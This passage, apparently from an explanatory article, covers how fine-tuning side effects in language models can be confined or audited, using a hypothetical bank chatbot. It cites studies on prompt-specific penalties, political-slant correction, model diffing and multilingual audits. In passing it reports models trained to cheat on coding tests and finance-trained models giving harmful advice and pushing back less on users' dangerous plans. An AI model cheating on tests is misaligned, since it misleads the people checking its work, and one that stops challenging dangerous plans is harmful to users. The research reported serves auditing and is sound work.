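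They tested this by training two small models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant":

| Model | Penalty | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty confined most of the habit to the context where the model had learned it, without weakening it there. It also worked on prompts that the penalty term didn't include. It was less effective at confining cheating on coding tests, where Llama's cheating rate under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%.

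This may not help the bank much, because the penalty distinguishes between prompts rather than topics. The bank would use its chatbot under the same prompt as in training, so the model's answers about crime could still reflect its new political slant. Zhao and colleagues did not test political spillover. A penalty on changes to the model's answers about politics would fit better, but the bank would need to know which topics to protect.

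The bank could also retrain the finished model. In experiments with survey answers, Liu and colleagues started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B that ranged from giving almost entirely Republican answers to giving almost entirely Democratic ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought all of them back to an even balance. Direct Preference Optimization on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and it corrected the most partisan models only when a clear majority of the answers in the data came from the opposing side. The test questions were reworded versions of questions in the corrective data, so the results don't show whether the correction would extend to topics that the data left out.

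### Changes that nobody thought to test

An audit based on a list of questions can detect only the changes those questions test for. Graham and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, and their finance models are an example. On the test of pushback against users' delusions and dangerous plans, the original model scored 0.74, the model trained on balanced finance answers scored 0.67, and the one trained on right-leaning finance answers scored 0.51. An auditor who expected training on finance advice to affect the model's politics would have had no reason to include this test, but its result may matter more to a bank's customers than the model's views on the environment.

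Auditors can avoid relying on the list by letting a program look for differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the program grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis. A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a search with a similar purpose that compares the models' internal features, even when the models have different designs.

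The search by Kempf and colleagues succeeded on a model trained on risky financial advice. It found that the model gave harmful advice more often than the original did. This description identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. On a second model, trained to assume that the user is a woman, the search found shorter answers and factual errors, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption itself. The researchers found that the model never stated the assumption in its responses to these prompts.

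That failure resembles the bank's problem. Customers who ask about loans rarely bring up prison sentences, so ordinary conversations would contain little evidence of a political shift. The auditor can choose prompts that invite opinions, but must first guess where the shift might be.

When Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, each test language had its own set of answers that tended to change, largely regardless of the training language. An audit conducted only in English could therefore miss changes in the model's Turkish answers. To test in more languages, the auditor would need a separate list of likely associations for each culture. Covering ten languages would increase the 40 tests to 400, with 20 expected false alarms before the second round.
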